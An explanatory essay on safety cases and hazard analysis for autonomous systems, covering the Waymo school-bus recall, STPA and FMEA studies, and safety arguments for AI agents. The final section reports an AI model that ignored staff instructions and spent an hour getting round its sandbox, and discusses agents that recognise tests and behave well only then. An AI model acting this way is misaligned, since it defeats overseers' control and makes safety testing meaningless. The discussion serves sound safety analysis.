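Eliminative argumentation, developed by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University in the 2010s, makes the search for doubts part of the argument. For each claim, the engineer lists defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence behind it or the step from the evidence to the claim. Her confidence grows as she removes them.

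Take the claim that the taxi detects any pedestrian in its path early enough to stop, with 300 successful runs against a moving dummy as evidence:

| Target | Defeater | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Somebody steps out from behind a van, closer than the taxi's stopping distance | The company slows the taxi beside parked vehicles and narrows the claim to people it could have detected in time |
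| Evidence | The dummies reflect radar better than people do | Engineers measure both, replace the dummies and repeat the runs |
| Inference | Success with upright walkers may not carry over to wheelchair users | None until the company tests with wheelchairs |

The engineer has now removed two of the three defeaters, a score written as 2|3 in eliminative argumentation. The score is a useful record of unfinished work but a poor measure of safety. A trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one, and an engineer who thinks of only two defeaters and removes both gets a perfect 2|2.

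Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in 2020. They want each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, so that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, and any remaining doubt is about the premises. The safety case records defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, along with the reasons for dismissing them, so a reviewer can see which doubts the developers considered. If a defeater turns out to be right, the developers have to change the system or the claim, or record the defeater as a residual doubt and justify accepting the risk. They can stop looking for defeaters when they believe no credible new information would change the decision.

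Assurance 2.0 also calls for estimating how likely the evidence would have been if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the pedestrian detector meets its target. If it passes an easy test, which a good detector passes 95% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, her confidence rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. If it passes a harder test, which a good detector passes 90% of the time and a bad one 5%, her confidence rises to 95%. An engineer with confirmation bias will be tempted to run the easy test because the detector is more likely to pass it.

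Under either method, each open Nimrod hazard would have been an unresolved defeater, and the people who wrote the safety case could not honestly have claimed that the aircraft was safe while dozens remained. But neither method would have put the duct on the list of hazards, because someone had to examine the duct and recognize the fire risk.

### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is very little evidence for or against the value of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work at York, where much of the method originated, call the supporting evidence "poor". The main review they found relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Reports of successful projects are mostly detailed anecdotes, and they are hard to compare because the systems differ so much. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will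 build the same system, such as a railway, both with and without a safety case to compare accident rates.

They think safety cases probably have some effect, if only because writing one takes money from other safety work. They want researchers to compare rival explanations of that effect, including unflattering ones. Writing the argument might help engineers understand their system, or it might keep them away from testing. An observer could test the first explanation by sitting with a team and counting how many design changes began with someone struggling to support a claim. If the benefit comes from that struggle, software that writes the argument automatically could remove the benefit.

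Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate a reader's confidence in a safety argument from her confidence in each part. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined these proposals in 2017 and found that their inventors usually supported them with a single example in which the answer looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway produced other examples with implausible answers, and concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

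Finding defeaters takes time, so researchers have begun to ask language models for them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 171 defeaters that an earlier team had generated for two industrial safety arguments. One was for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beam. One of the collider defeaters was that the argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where in the argument, and why.

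The experts often disagreed. On the "why" scores for the cruise control, they matched on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. But both gave high scores so often that they would have matched on about 57% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.56 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The highest kappa was 0.44, for "where" in the cruise-control case.

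Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the defeaters that the experts had scored alike. It reproduced the expert scores fairly well, with an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.84 out of 1. This could save reviewers time, but a clear and specific objection can score well even if it is wrong or unimportant. Nobody recorded whether a defeater led an engineer to a hazard she had missed. Newer models may also write better defeaters than these, which date from 2024 or earlier. A more useful test would give a model a safety case written before an accident and check whether it finds the fatal gap, although the model's training data may already include accounts of any accident as famous as the Nimrod's.

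### Watching a claim in service

A safety performance indicator is a measurement attached to a particular claim in the safety case, with a threshold at which the company stops treating the claim as established. Suppose the taxi company claims that its taxis wrongly pass at most one stopped school bus in 10,000, and that the fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week. At that rate, the company should expect one violation every two weeks. If it sets the threshold at three violations in one week, the fleet will reach it by chance about once in 70 weeks. If a bad software release multiplies the rate by ten, the fleet has an 87% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week.

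The company has to count encounters with school buses as well as violations, because a week without violations in July, when schools are closed, doesn't show that the taxis handle buses correctly. It also has to decide beforehand what to do when the alarm goes off, because otherwise the taxis will keep driving past buses while managers argue about the response.

An up-to-date safety case makes the consequences of a change easier to trace. Hawkins's method ends with a stage for monitoring and updating the case, and he would separate the argument about operation from the argument about design. Marked links between the two show operators which design claims depend on them. If engineers replace the software that predicts what other road users will do, every claim that relied on tests of the old version is unproven until somebody repeats the tests or explains why the old results still apply.

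### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's taxis also had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the taxis predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's later recall report to NHTSA, some taxis waiting for a school bus then calculated that they might be impeding it, and drove on to get out of its way. The feature for making way had not changed, but it was dangerous in combination with the new prediction software.

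On 22 September a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The taxi stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week.

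Waymo had found an incident on 22 September through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers noticed that taxis were passing buses more often and identified the cause. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, 38 days after the first known incident, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

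The Austin school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, had counted 19 violations by 20 November. It asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company had a better fix, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). After the construction-zone incidents of 2026, by contrast, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes.

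Waymo defended its taxis by saying they deal with school buses better than people do, but the public figures are not enough to check this. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that the taxis handle thousands of encounters safely every week. If Waymo is right, sending passengers to human drivers at school times could make children less safe. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 violations by Waymo taxis by mid-January, out of more than 7,000 by all vehicles, or about 0.34%. Assuming both counts cover the same months, Waymo did better than average only if its taxis accounted for more than 0.34% of encounters with stopped buses, and Waymo has not published that share.

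An Austin police official said in the same report that about 98% of drivers who received one citation did not receive a second that semester, while Waymo kept receiving them. The comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, since a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver. But it is also partly fair, because the taxis share their software and Waymo could correct all of them at once if it knew what to change.

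### "The update removes the hazard"

Call the hazard H3: a taxi moves past a school bus that is signalling traffic to stop. The recall report claims only that the update "addresses this issue", and Waymo said it believed the fixes were sufficient to boost safety, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The stronger claim, which parents would naturally want, would need an argument like this one:

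- **Goal G6:** The update removes H3.
- **Strategy S3:** Argue that the update corrects the cause and has reached every taxi.
- **Goal G7:** Taxis passed buses because the software put making way for a bus above waiting for it.
- **Goal G8:** The updated software waits until the bus has stopped signalling.
- **Solution Sn4:** Waymo's validation of the fix.
- **Goal G9:** Every affected taxi has the update.
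- **Solution Sn5:** The installation records for 5 to 17 November.

The dates cast doubt on G7. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May, but the recall report dates the behaviour from the August release. Austin and Atlanta together had also recorded 25 violations by 20 November, about twice the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect. Some of that gap may exist because not every violation leads to a citation. Austin's transport director also told School Transportation News that some taxis did not stop at all, whereas the defect concerned taxis that were stopping or had already stopped.

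Later events cast doubt on G8. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two taxis. Two or three more violations followed. The district's count rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 on 12 January, a period with roughly five weeks of school. Austin's earlier rate of 19 in 13 weeks would have produced about seven more violations in that time, rather than five. Even if the update had changed nothing, a count of five or fewer would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so these figures are weak evidence of any improvement.

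The defeaters of G6 then look like this:

| Defeater | Evidence for it | State |
|---|---|---|
| Some taxis passed buses for another reason | Cases before the August release, and taxis that never stopped | Unresolved |
| Waymo's tests differed from real bus stops | Violations after the update and after the car-park tests | Unresolved |
| A remote assistant tells a waiting taxi to go | The Austin incident of 12 January 2026 | Confirmed |
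| A later release brings the behaviour back | The August release caused it by changing another function | Needs a test of every release |
| Some taxis missed the update | None; Waymo reports updating all 3,067 | Resolved, on Waymo's word |

One confirmed defeater is enough to refute G6. Waymo could still defend the narrower claim that the update stops taxis from driving off when their software determines that they are in the bus's way. That claim would be useful, but it would not justify telling a school district that the problem was solved.

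### The remote assistant as a controller

In the Austin incident of 12 January, the taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and four others drove past while it waited. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the taxi drove past the bus because the assistant answered incorrectly.

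NHTSA had asked about this possibility 40 days earlier. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, defined the system under investigation as including anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the driving. The agency asked what part remote assistance played around stopped buses, how an assistant decided that a taxi could proceed, and how Waymo changed the assistants' interface. It also asked how many stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered, the figure missing from the comparison with human drivers. The recall report filed a week later describes only a software change.

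In STPA, the assistant is a controller whose answer acts as a command. The unsafe control action is to answer "No" while the bus is signalling. The NTSB has not said why the assistant did so, but an analyst could write several loss scenarios without knowing:

- **Scenario D:** The video is too small or too slow to show the stop arm and the strobing lights clearly.
- **Scenario E:** The question combines two things, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. The assistant is unsure about one of them and answers "No" to the whole.
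- **Scenario F:** Other vehicles are driving past, so the assistant assumes that passing is allowed.

These scenarios lead to requirements that no change to the driving software alone would meet:

- **R5:** The assistant answers separate questions about the bus, the lights and the stop arm, and can reply "cannot tell", which keeps the taxi waiting.
- **R6:** A "No" releases the taxi only if its own cameras also show that the signals are off, or if a second assistant with a live view agrees.
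- **R7:** The company checks every such answer against recorded video and uses the rate of wrong releases as a safety performance indicator.
- **R8:** If that rate passes its threshold, managers suspend driving near bus stops at school times.

Invented figures show why R7 should have its own count. Suppose taxis meet 5,000 stopped buses a week and ask for help with a tenth of them, and assistants wrongly release one in 200 of those taxis. That makes two or three violations a week, and perfectly correcting the software's priorities would prevent none of them. R6 would prevent fewer of them than seems likely at first if both assistants have to rely on the same poor video.

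Under these requirements, a taxi could wait a long time behind a broken-down bus whose lights are stuck on, so R5 and R6 would need a way for staff to resolve such cases. Removing the assistants altogether would be worse, because nobody could then help a taxi whose software can't determine what to do.

### The query of November 2026

NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency wants to judge Waymo's software fix and find out what caused the incidents after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing, reports that the agency kept the total number of incidents confidential.

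NHTSA found that most of the incidents came after the update, so the update did not remove the hazard, unless nearly all the later reports are mistaken. It may still have made incidents less frequent. If there were 40 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the update and 60 in the 35 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 44%. The fleet may also have grown, in which case the rate per encounter would have fallen by more.

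Waymo claimed in The Straits Times that it had received no citations since March. If that claim is complete, it is better evidence than anything the company offered in December. Austin alone had been recording about one violation a week, and at that rate some 20 weeks of school without any would be almost impossible by chance. Something must have changed, but it could be the software, the remote assistance, the taxis' routes or the way the district issues citations. Each would support a different claim in the safety case, and only some would still protect children in a city where Waymo has just begun to drive.

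Waymo also favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that companies can keep updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The present form suits a faulty part with one defect, one remedy and a completion date for the repair, but it has no obvious place for the wording of a question on a screen in Michigan. As of mid-November 2026, NHTSA's query and the NTSB's investigation both remain open. The NTSB began its investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

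## Why accident-model methods for autonomous systems are underdeveloped

When NHTSA and the NTSB finish investigating Waymo and the school buses, other companies will want to know whether their own vehicles have the same problem. They will need a method for turning somebody else's accident into entries in their own hazard logs. Many specialists think that such methods are immature. In 2022 an international workshop called for better ways of assessing the risks of autonomous systems, and for a smaller gap between academic research and the experience of industry and regulators, according to Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*. But "immature" could mean almost anything. A fair test needs criteria that a method can pass or fail, such as these:

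- **Agreement:** Two competent teams that separately analyse the same design find mostly the same hazards.
- **Discovery:** The method finds real hazards that other methods miss.
- **Learned components:** It helps analysts work out how software trained on examples could contribute to an accident.
- **Likelihood:** It supports at least a rough estimate of how often each hazard will lead to harm.
- **Feedback:** Findings about one accident lead to specific changes in the safety cases of other systems.

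A company can use several methods, so no single one has to do all of this. Methods for conventional systems would also fail some of the tests, so a method's failure on a test does not prove that autonomy is the cause.

### Which method finds more hazards

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students in Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: the doors of a train, the anti-lock brakes of a car and the collision-warning system of an aircraft. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to apply it, after which each group agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

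| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all correct answers that a method finds. They had no list of correct answers, and instead divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The three shares add up to 100%, so they seem to have counted a requirement twice if two methods produced it. The column shows that STPA produced the longest lists, but not that it missed the fewest hazards. The types used for the second column came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, so STPA, which she designed around those flaws, was likely to do well on it.

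With STPA, the students produced about 36% more requirements than with FMEA, but took 23% more time. They used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with a longer limit.

Experiments with working engineers are rarer. *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* compared ordinary fault trees with a newer kind that gives each component its own small tree. The 18 participants came from industry and academia, and their numbers of correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods.

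Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used both methods to analyse a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. Eleven of STPA's hazards had no counterpart on the FMEA list, and STPA missed eight that FMEA found. (The paper's text gives nine rather than 11, apparently because two of STPA's broader hazards each match two of FMEA's.)

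Only STPA's list included unnecessary braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. Analysts using STPA are likely to think of this because they ask what happens if a controller gives a command at the wrong time. Only FMEA's list included failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, which the analyst rated among the most serious. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as late messages.

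A company that used only one of the methods would have missed more than a quarter of the known hazards. The overlap between the two separate searches suggests a total of about 36 to 42 hazards, depending on how the overlap is counted, so the two analysts together may have missed between six and twelve. Neither found any hazards from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involved little human input, but its first action is to warn a driver, who may have stopped watching the road because the car can brake by itself.

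*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* is more decisive, concluding that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, in which analysts ask how each function of a system could go wrong. STPA arguably passes the discovery test, if passing means finding some hazards that other methods miss. The same evidence suggests that FMEA passes too.

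### Whether two analysts would agree

Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the study of the braking system can show how closely two analysts using the same method would agree. In Stuttgart, only one group applied each method to each system. In the braking study, someone with about 20 years in industry did the FMEA and someone with about five years in research did the STPA, so some of the differences between their lists may reflect the people more than the methods. Sulaman and colleagues themselves cite the engineer Felix Redmill, who argued in 2002 that two risk analysts given the same information will very probably get different results.

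The clearest evidence on whether analysts agree comes from a different task, sorting the causes of past incidents into categories. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) worked with an air traffic control unit on three field studies of the Australian military's version of HFACS, a scheme for classifying human and organisational failures. Analysts agreed little with each other on either the detailed causes or the broad categories, and people who classified the same incidents again months later often classified them differently. STPA might do better or worse, since its analysts first build a model of the system, and two analysts may build different models.

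*Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to identify ways a driverless vehicle could cause anxiety, confusion or loss of trust. It includes a guide and standard worksheets for each step, intended to make the results more uniform. An independent team tried the method in an automated-driving project, and Sirgabsou and colleagues report that practitioners can apply it consistently. The worksheets may well help, but one team's results cannot show that another team would reach the same results.

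Disagreement between teams is less damaging if a company can afford several of them. If each team finds 60% of the hazards and misses hazards independently of the others, three teams will together find 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because teams trained from the same handbook will tend to miss the same hazards. Perfect agreement could therefore mean either that the teams found every hazard or that they all missed the same ones, so researchers should check both how much teams agree and what share of the hazards they find.

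Language models could serve as inexpensive extra analysts. In 2023 Qi, Zhao and colleagues tested ChatGPT as an STPA analyst on an emergency-braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. They judged it too unreliable to work alone, but found that it could outperform human experts when people worked with it in a carefully designed way. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about reliability may be out of date. A company could now have a model repeat an analysis 50 times overnight, but the runs would share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so all 50 could miss a real hazard.

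### Learned components

An analyst using STPA can sometimes guard against errors by a learned pedestrian detector without knowing how the detector works. For example, a rule that keeps a taxi still after a collision protects people even if the detector is wrong. This approach works less well in ordinary traffic, because a taxi that stopped whenever its detector might be wrong would never move. The analyst then needs to know in which scenes the detector tends to fail, and she cannot learn this from STPA.

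Investigators also have difficulty explaining an autonomous system's decisions after a crash. Correa-Jullian and colleagues point out that even the system's designers may be unable to explain a particular decision. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could follow the software's changing classifications because Uber's system recorded them at a stage between sensing and braking.

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses such intermediate records to automate part of the search for causes. The tool reads the messages sent between parts of a driving system. It divides a recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and discards those unrelated to the crash. It then uses safety rules to pick out the dangerous frames and examines the predictions and plans in each.

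In one simulated crash, a car overtook another vehicle near a junction because it had wrongly predicted what a third vehicle would do. By the time it corrected the prediction, it was less than 14 metres from the third vehicle and travelling at 39 kilometres an hour, so its decision to give way came too late. The tool cut the recording from 17 seconds to four and identified the wrong prediction, the decision to overtake and some skidding as causes.

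Sun and colleagues tried the tool on 110 simulated crashes of Apollo, a driving system developed by the Chinese company Baidu, and it found at least one cause in 103 of them. They also planted faults in Apollo and collected another 1,206 crashes. The tool correctly identified causes in 96% of the crashes triggered by prediction errors and 86% of those triggered by planning errors. This second test is better than most in the field because they had planted the faults and so knew what had gone wrong.

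Two of the tool's five categories cover wrong predictions, two cover bad planning, and the fifth covers a vehicle out of control. None covers perception, so the tool would probably report the positions that Uber's software discarded as a wrong prediction, and an engineer would still have to find out why the prediction was wrong. The tool found a vehicle out of control 103 times, which is also the number of crashes it could explain. If that means once in each crash, the category doesn't help distinguish the crashes. The method also depends on separate parts that exchange messages, so it would have much less to analyze in a system where one network turns camera images directly into steering.

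### Estimating likelihood

STPA has no step for ranking hazards by risk, as Sulaman and colleagues note. FMEA does, but its risk scores can be misleading. In their study, the analyst rated the probability of each failure from 1 to 5, where 1 meant 0.01% and 5 meant 50%. A failure rated 5 was therefore 5,000 times as likely as one rated 1, but it counted for only five times as much when the analyst multiplied this rating by the others.

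Their detection scale, as described, gives a 5 to a cause that existing checks would almost certainly catch, which makes it a higher priority than one the checks would miss. Engineers normally do the reverse, so this may be a mistake in the description. A reader who saw only the final priority numbers would have no reason to suspect that the scale might be reversed.

Sirgabsou and colleagues add a ranking to their version of STPA. Analysts rate each psychological effect on the same three scales that ISO 26262 uses for physical hazards, and a table turns the ratings into a level from A to D, or a lower grade that needs no special measures. The ranking helps a company decide what to work on first, but premise 4 of the safety argument depends on how often the vehicle will make the wrong decision in a given situation, which the ranking doesn't estimate.

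Companies can measure some of these rates in service. A company whose taxis drive millions of miles a week can soon measure how often they brake for no reason and attach that rate to a hazard from STPA. For something as rare as a person trapped under a taxi, the analyst will usually have to combine a few measured rates with guesses, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of the guesses.

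### What crash reports leave out

Companies can learn from each other's accidents only if someone publishes the causes. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and according to the California State Assembly, they reported 927 in the year to June 2026. The reports give the place, time, speed, damage and injuries, with a short narrative. But under the 2021 order, companies could ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three items an analyst would most need to find causes: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the narrative.

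The usual crash categories do not separate crashes by cause. The Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. One of these vehicles may have been hit while stopped at a red light, while another may have braked for an object that did not exist. A company can learn from the second crash only if it can distinguish it from the first.

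California's old rules required companies testing automated vehicles to report each year when the autonomous mode was switched off, and why. Companies differed over what to count in these "disengagement" reports, and the rule did not apply to commercial service. But the reports covered both failures of the technology and cases where the test driver had to take over to keep people safe, even if nothing had failed.

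The rules of April 2026 abolished these reports. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over in response to a "system failure", which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a test driver grabs the wheel because a car with every part working is about to drive between construction cones, it is unclear whether the company has to report it. The definition extends to degraded performance, so a cautious company might report it, but another could honestly say that nothing had malfunctioned. The regulators may not have had an accident model in mind, but the wording fits the old view that accidents begin with failures.

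In other ways the new rules are an improvement. When a company reports a stranded vehicle, it must say how long the vehicle was stuck, whether it was on railway tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck at once. California's regulator used to learn of such cases only from social media and the news. Reports of hard braking must name the type of object the software detected, which gives a little information about how the software interpreted its surroundings.

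Recall reports sometimes give better explanations than crash reports, as Pony.ai's did. But a company files a recall only after it or NHTSA decides there is a safety defect, and even a good recall report describes only one company's software. Another company still has to work out what the equivalent mistake would be in its own system, and there is no standard method for this.

### Why the methods have not developed further

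Aviation safety engineers had decades of crashes to learn from, while driverless vehicles have caused few serious injuries. The Assembly counts 218 injury crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021, of which 183 involved minor injuries and seven involved serious ones. Having so few serious crashes to study makes accident research harder, but this only partly explains why the methods are underdeveloped. Researchers could also learn from the hundreds of minor crashes and stranded vehicles each year if they knew the causes. The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash shows that researchers can learn more from one thorough investigation than from a thousand brief reports.

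Commercial secrecy is probably more important. A company's records of what its software perceived could help a competitor or a lawyer suing the company, so it has good reason to keep them private. Cruise did eventually publish Exponent's analysis, which explained the crash in enough detail for outsiders to derive requirements from it, but by then Cruise had lost its permit and its chief executive.

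Another explanation is that researchers and practitioners work too separately. In 2013 Underwood and Waterson published interviews with 42 safety experts from ten countries, in industries such as rail, aviation and shipping. They wanted to know why investigators seldom used the systemic methods that researchers recommended, and what kept people from hearing of the methods, adopting them or using them. They concluded that researchers should fit the methods to practitioners' needs and explain their work better. The interviews came before driverless taxis, but participants in the 2022 workshop were still calling for a smaller gap between research and practice.

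In a 2024 interview study with experts on automated driving, Nouri, Berger and Törner found a more specific obstacle. STPA starts from a model of the whole system, but carmakers divide the work among many teams and suppliers, and the people writing one piece of software may never see the whole system. They then have trouble connecting their own analysis to the analysis of the complete vehicle, and the problem returns whenever somebody updates the software.

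Regulators have also left the choice of method to manufacturers, as in the UN rules of 2026. This lets companies adopt better methods as they appear, but their hazard analyses can be hard to compare, so experience with any one method accumulates slowly.

These explanations don't account for the lack of evidence on whether analysts using the same method reach the same results, because testing this needs no accidents, secret data or new regulations. With 42 students instead of 21, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner could have had two groups apply each method to each system, which would have given some evidence of how often the groups agree. Researchers who develop a method have more reason to publish another application of it than to test whether different analysts get the same results with it.

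### Learning from the Watchkeeper crashes

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone that takes off and lands automatically while a crew supervises it from the ground. The army lost five between 2014 and 2018. Researchers at the University of York analyzed these losses to try to build an accident model for a whole class of autonomous system, and developed a framework from them.

Two of the crashes, as the military inquiries described them, show why this is promising. In October 2014 a Watchkeeper was landing at an airfield in west Wales when its computer registered a touchdown. The aircraft was still in the air, and the computer lowered its nose as if it were on the runway. The crew had turned on an override that disabled some of the protections against a bad landing. In June 2018 another Watchkeeper touched down at the same airfield, but its computer did not register the touchdown,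 and the aircraft began to take off again for a second landing attempt. The operator saw it running off the runway and cut the engine, but by then it was climbing, and it came down in a tree.

Describing these crashes by their outcomes, with one aircraft hitting the runway and the other a tree, hides a similarity that appears when an analyst examines what each controller took to be true. In one crash the computer registered a landing that hadn't happened, and in the other it failed to register one that had. The crews' actions also made sense only if they were mistaken about what the aircraft was doing. A company with delivery drones could ask how its drones detect that they have landed, and what happens if an operator intervenes just as the software changes its plan. The idea also applies beyond drones, since the Airbus that ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993 had a similar problem detecting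 touchdown.

Five accidents cannot show that a list of causes is complete. If some type of cause is behind one in ten such accidents, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it appears in none of the first five. Researchers would need 29 accidents to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The five were also far from a random sample. They involved one design, one operator and a small number of airfields, and two of the aircraft were lost over the sea within two months of each other. Researchers may therefore learn less from them than from five unrelated accidents.

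Watchkeeper also had a crew watching it, and the crew's actions mattered in both landing accidents. By the definition used for driverless taxis, it is closer to a supervised machine than an autonomous one. Analysts of other systems can therefore draw good questions from a framework based on its losses, but using that framework is weak evidence that they have asked all the questions they should.

### Whether the methods are only underused

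Some engineers would reply that the existing methods are good enough and that companies should use them more. They can point to a growing set of standards, and standards bodies don't usually standardize a method until engineers have had a good deal of practice with it. SAE International, the engineering body that defined the levels of driving automation, has published J3187, a recommended practice for using STPA on cars, and more recently J3307, a standard for using it in any industry. ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard on functional insufficiencies, includes an example of STPA in an annex.

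The accidents also support this view, because an analyst with an ordinary method and enough time could have found the hazards behind the Tempe crash, the Cruise dragging incident and the mistake by Waymo's remote assistant in Austin. The Stuttgart students produced useful requirements after only two hours of training, so the effort of trying such a method is not prohibitive.

This argument relies partly on hindsight, because an analyst working before these accidents would not have known which of her many questions mattered most. A ranking by likelihood would have helped her, but STPA does not provide one. A standard also does not guarantee that two teams would get the same results. J3307 can give them the same steps and terms, which should help, but they still have to decide which controllers to draw and which beliefs could be wrong.

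The two views also overlap more than their supporters suggest. Carmakers may avoid STPA because it assumes that one team can see the whole system. If so, they underuse it because nobody has fully adapted it to the way they work. Nouri and colleagues propose linking analyses at different levels of a design, in an attempt to fix the method so that people will use it.

On present evidence, the methods can find many hazards that companies have missed, so companies have no excuse for waiting for better ones. But following J3307 is not enough to prove to a regulator that a hazard log is complete. A regulator could reasonably require two separate analyses with different methods, and ask the company to explain every hazard that appears in only one of them. For the braking system that Sulaman and colleagues studied, the company would have had to explain 19 of the 30 hazards.

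## Safety arguments for autonomous software agents

A company that gives an AI agent access to its computers has to justify the decision in much the same way as a company that puts driverless taxis on the road. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites without a person approving each step. An agent that fixes bugs overnight for a software firm, for example, could delete customers' records, publish a secret or break into another firm's computers. The firm's safety argument would need the same five premises as the taxi company's, and all five are harder to support for an agent.

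### The five premises for an agent

Premise 1, on the operating domain, can be hard to support for a software agent, although it looks easier than for a taxi because the firm chooses which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. An agent with 20 tools has about ten trillion possible ten-step sequences (20¹⁰), and a web browser brings much of the internet into the domain. Unlike a taxi, a capable agent may also look for a way out of its domain.

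OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was entered in a public contest in training small language models. Staff told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent about an hour finding a way around its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access.

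The same sandbox had contained the earlier models, so the new hazard came from the new model's persistence and skill. The main difficulty with premise 2 is that a hazard log for an agent depends on what the model can do and tends to do, and both can change when the firm replaces the model, even if the tools, network and task stay the same. Some causes are familiar from cars. For example, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which carmakers would call a functional insufficiency. Training the model to remember them helped.

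Premise 3 relies heavily on tests, which lose much of their value if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that an agent always keeps to its limits, and thinks that otherwise it would break them in 5% of real tasks. An agent that broke them at that rate would pass 100 realistic tests only 0.6% of the time, so a clean result would raise her confidence above 99%. If that agent recognised 95% of the tests and behaved well in those, it would pass all 100 about 78% of the time, and a clean result would raise her confidence only to 84%.

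For premise 4, a taxi company can compare its injury record with that of human drivers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often have to compare an AI system with people or older software that nobody certified, and can claim only that it is no worse. They also see a problem with premise 5, because a firm that builds its agent on another company's model may not control when the model changes, or even know that it has.

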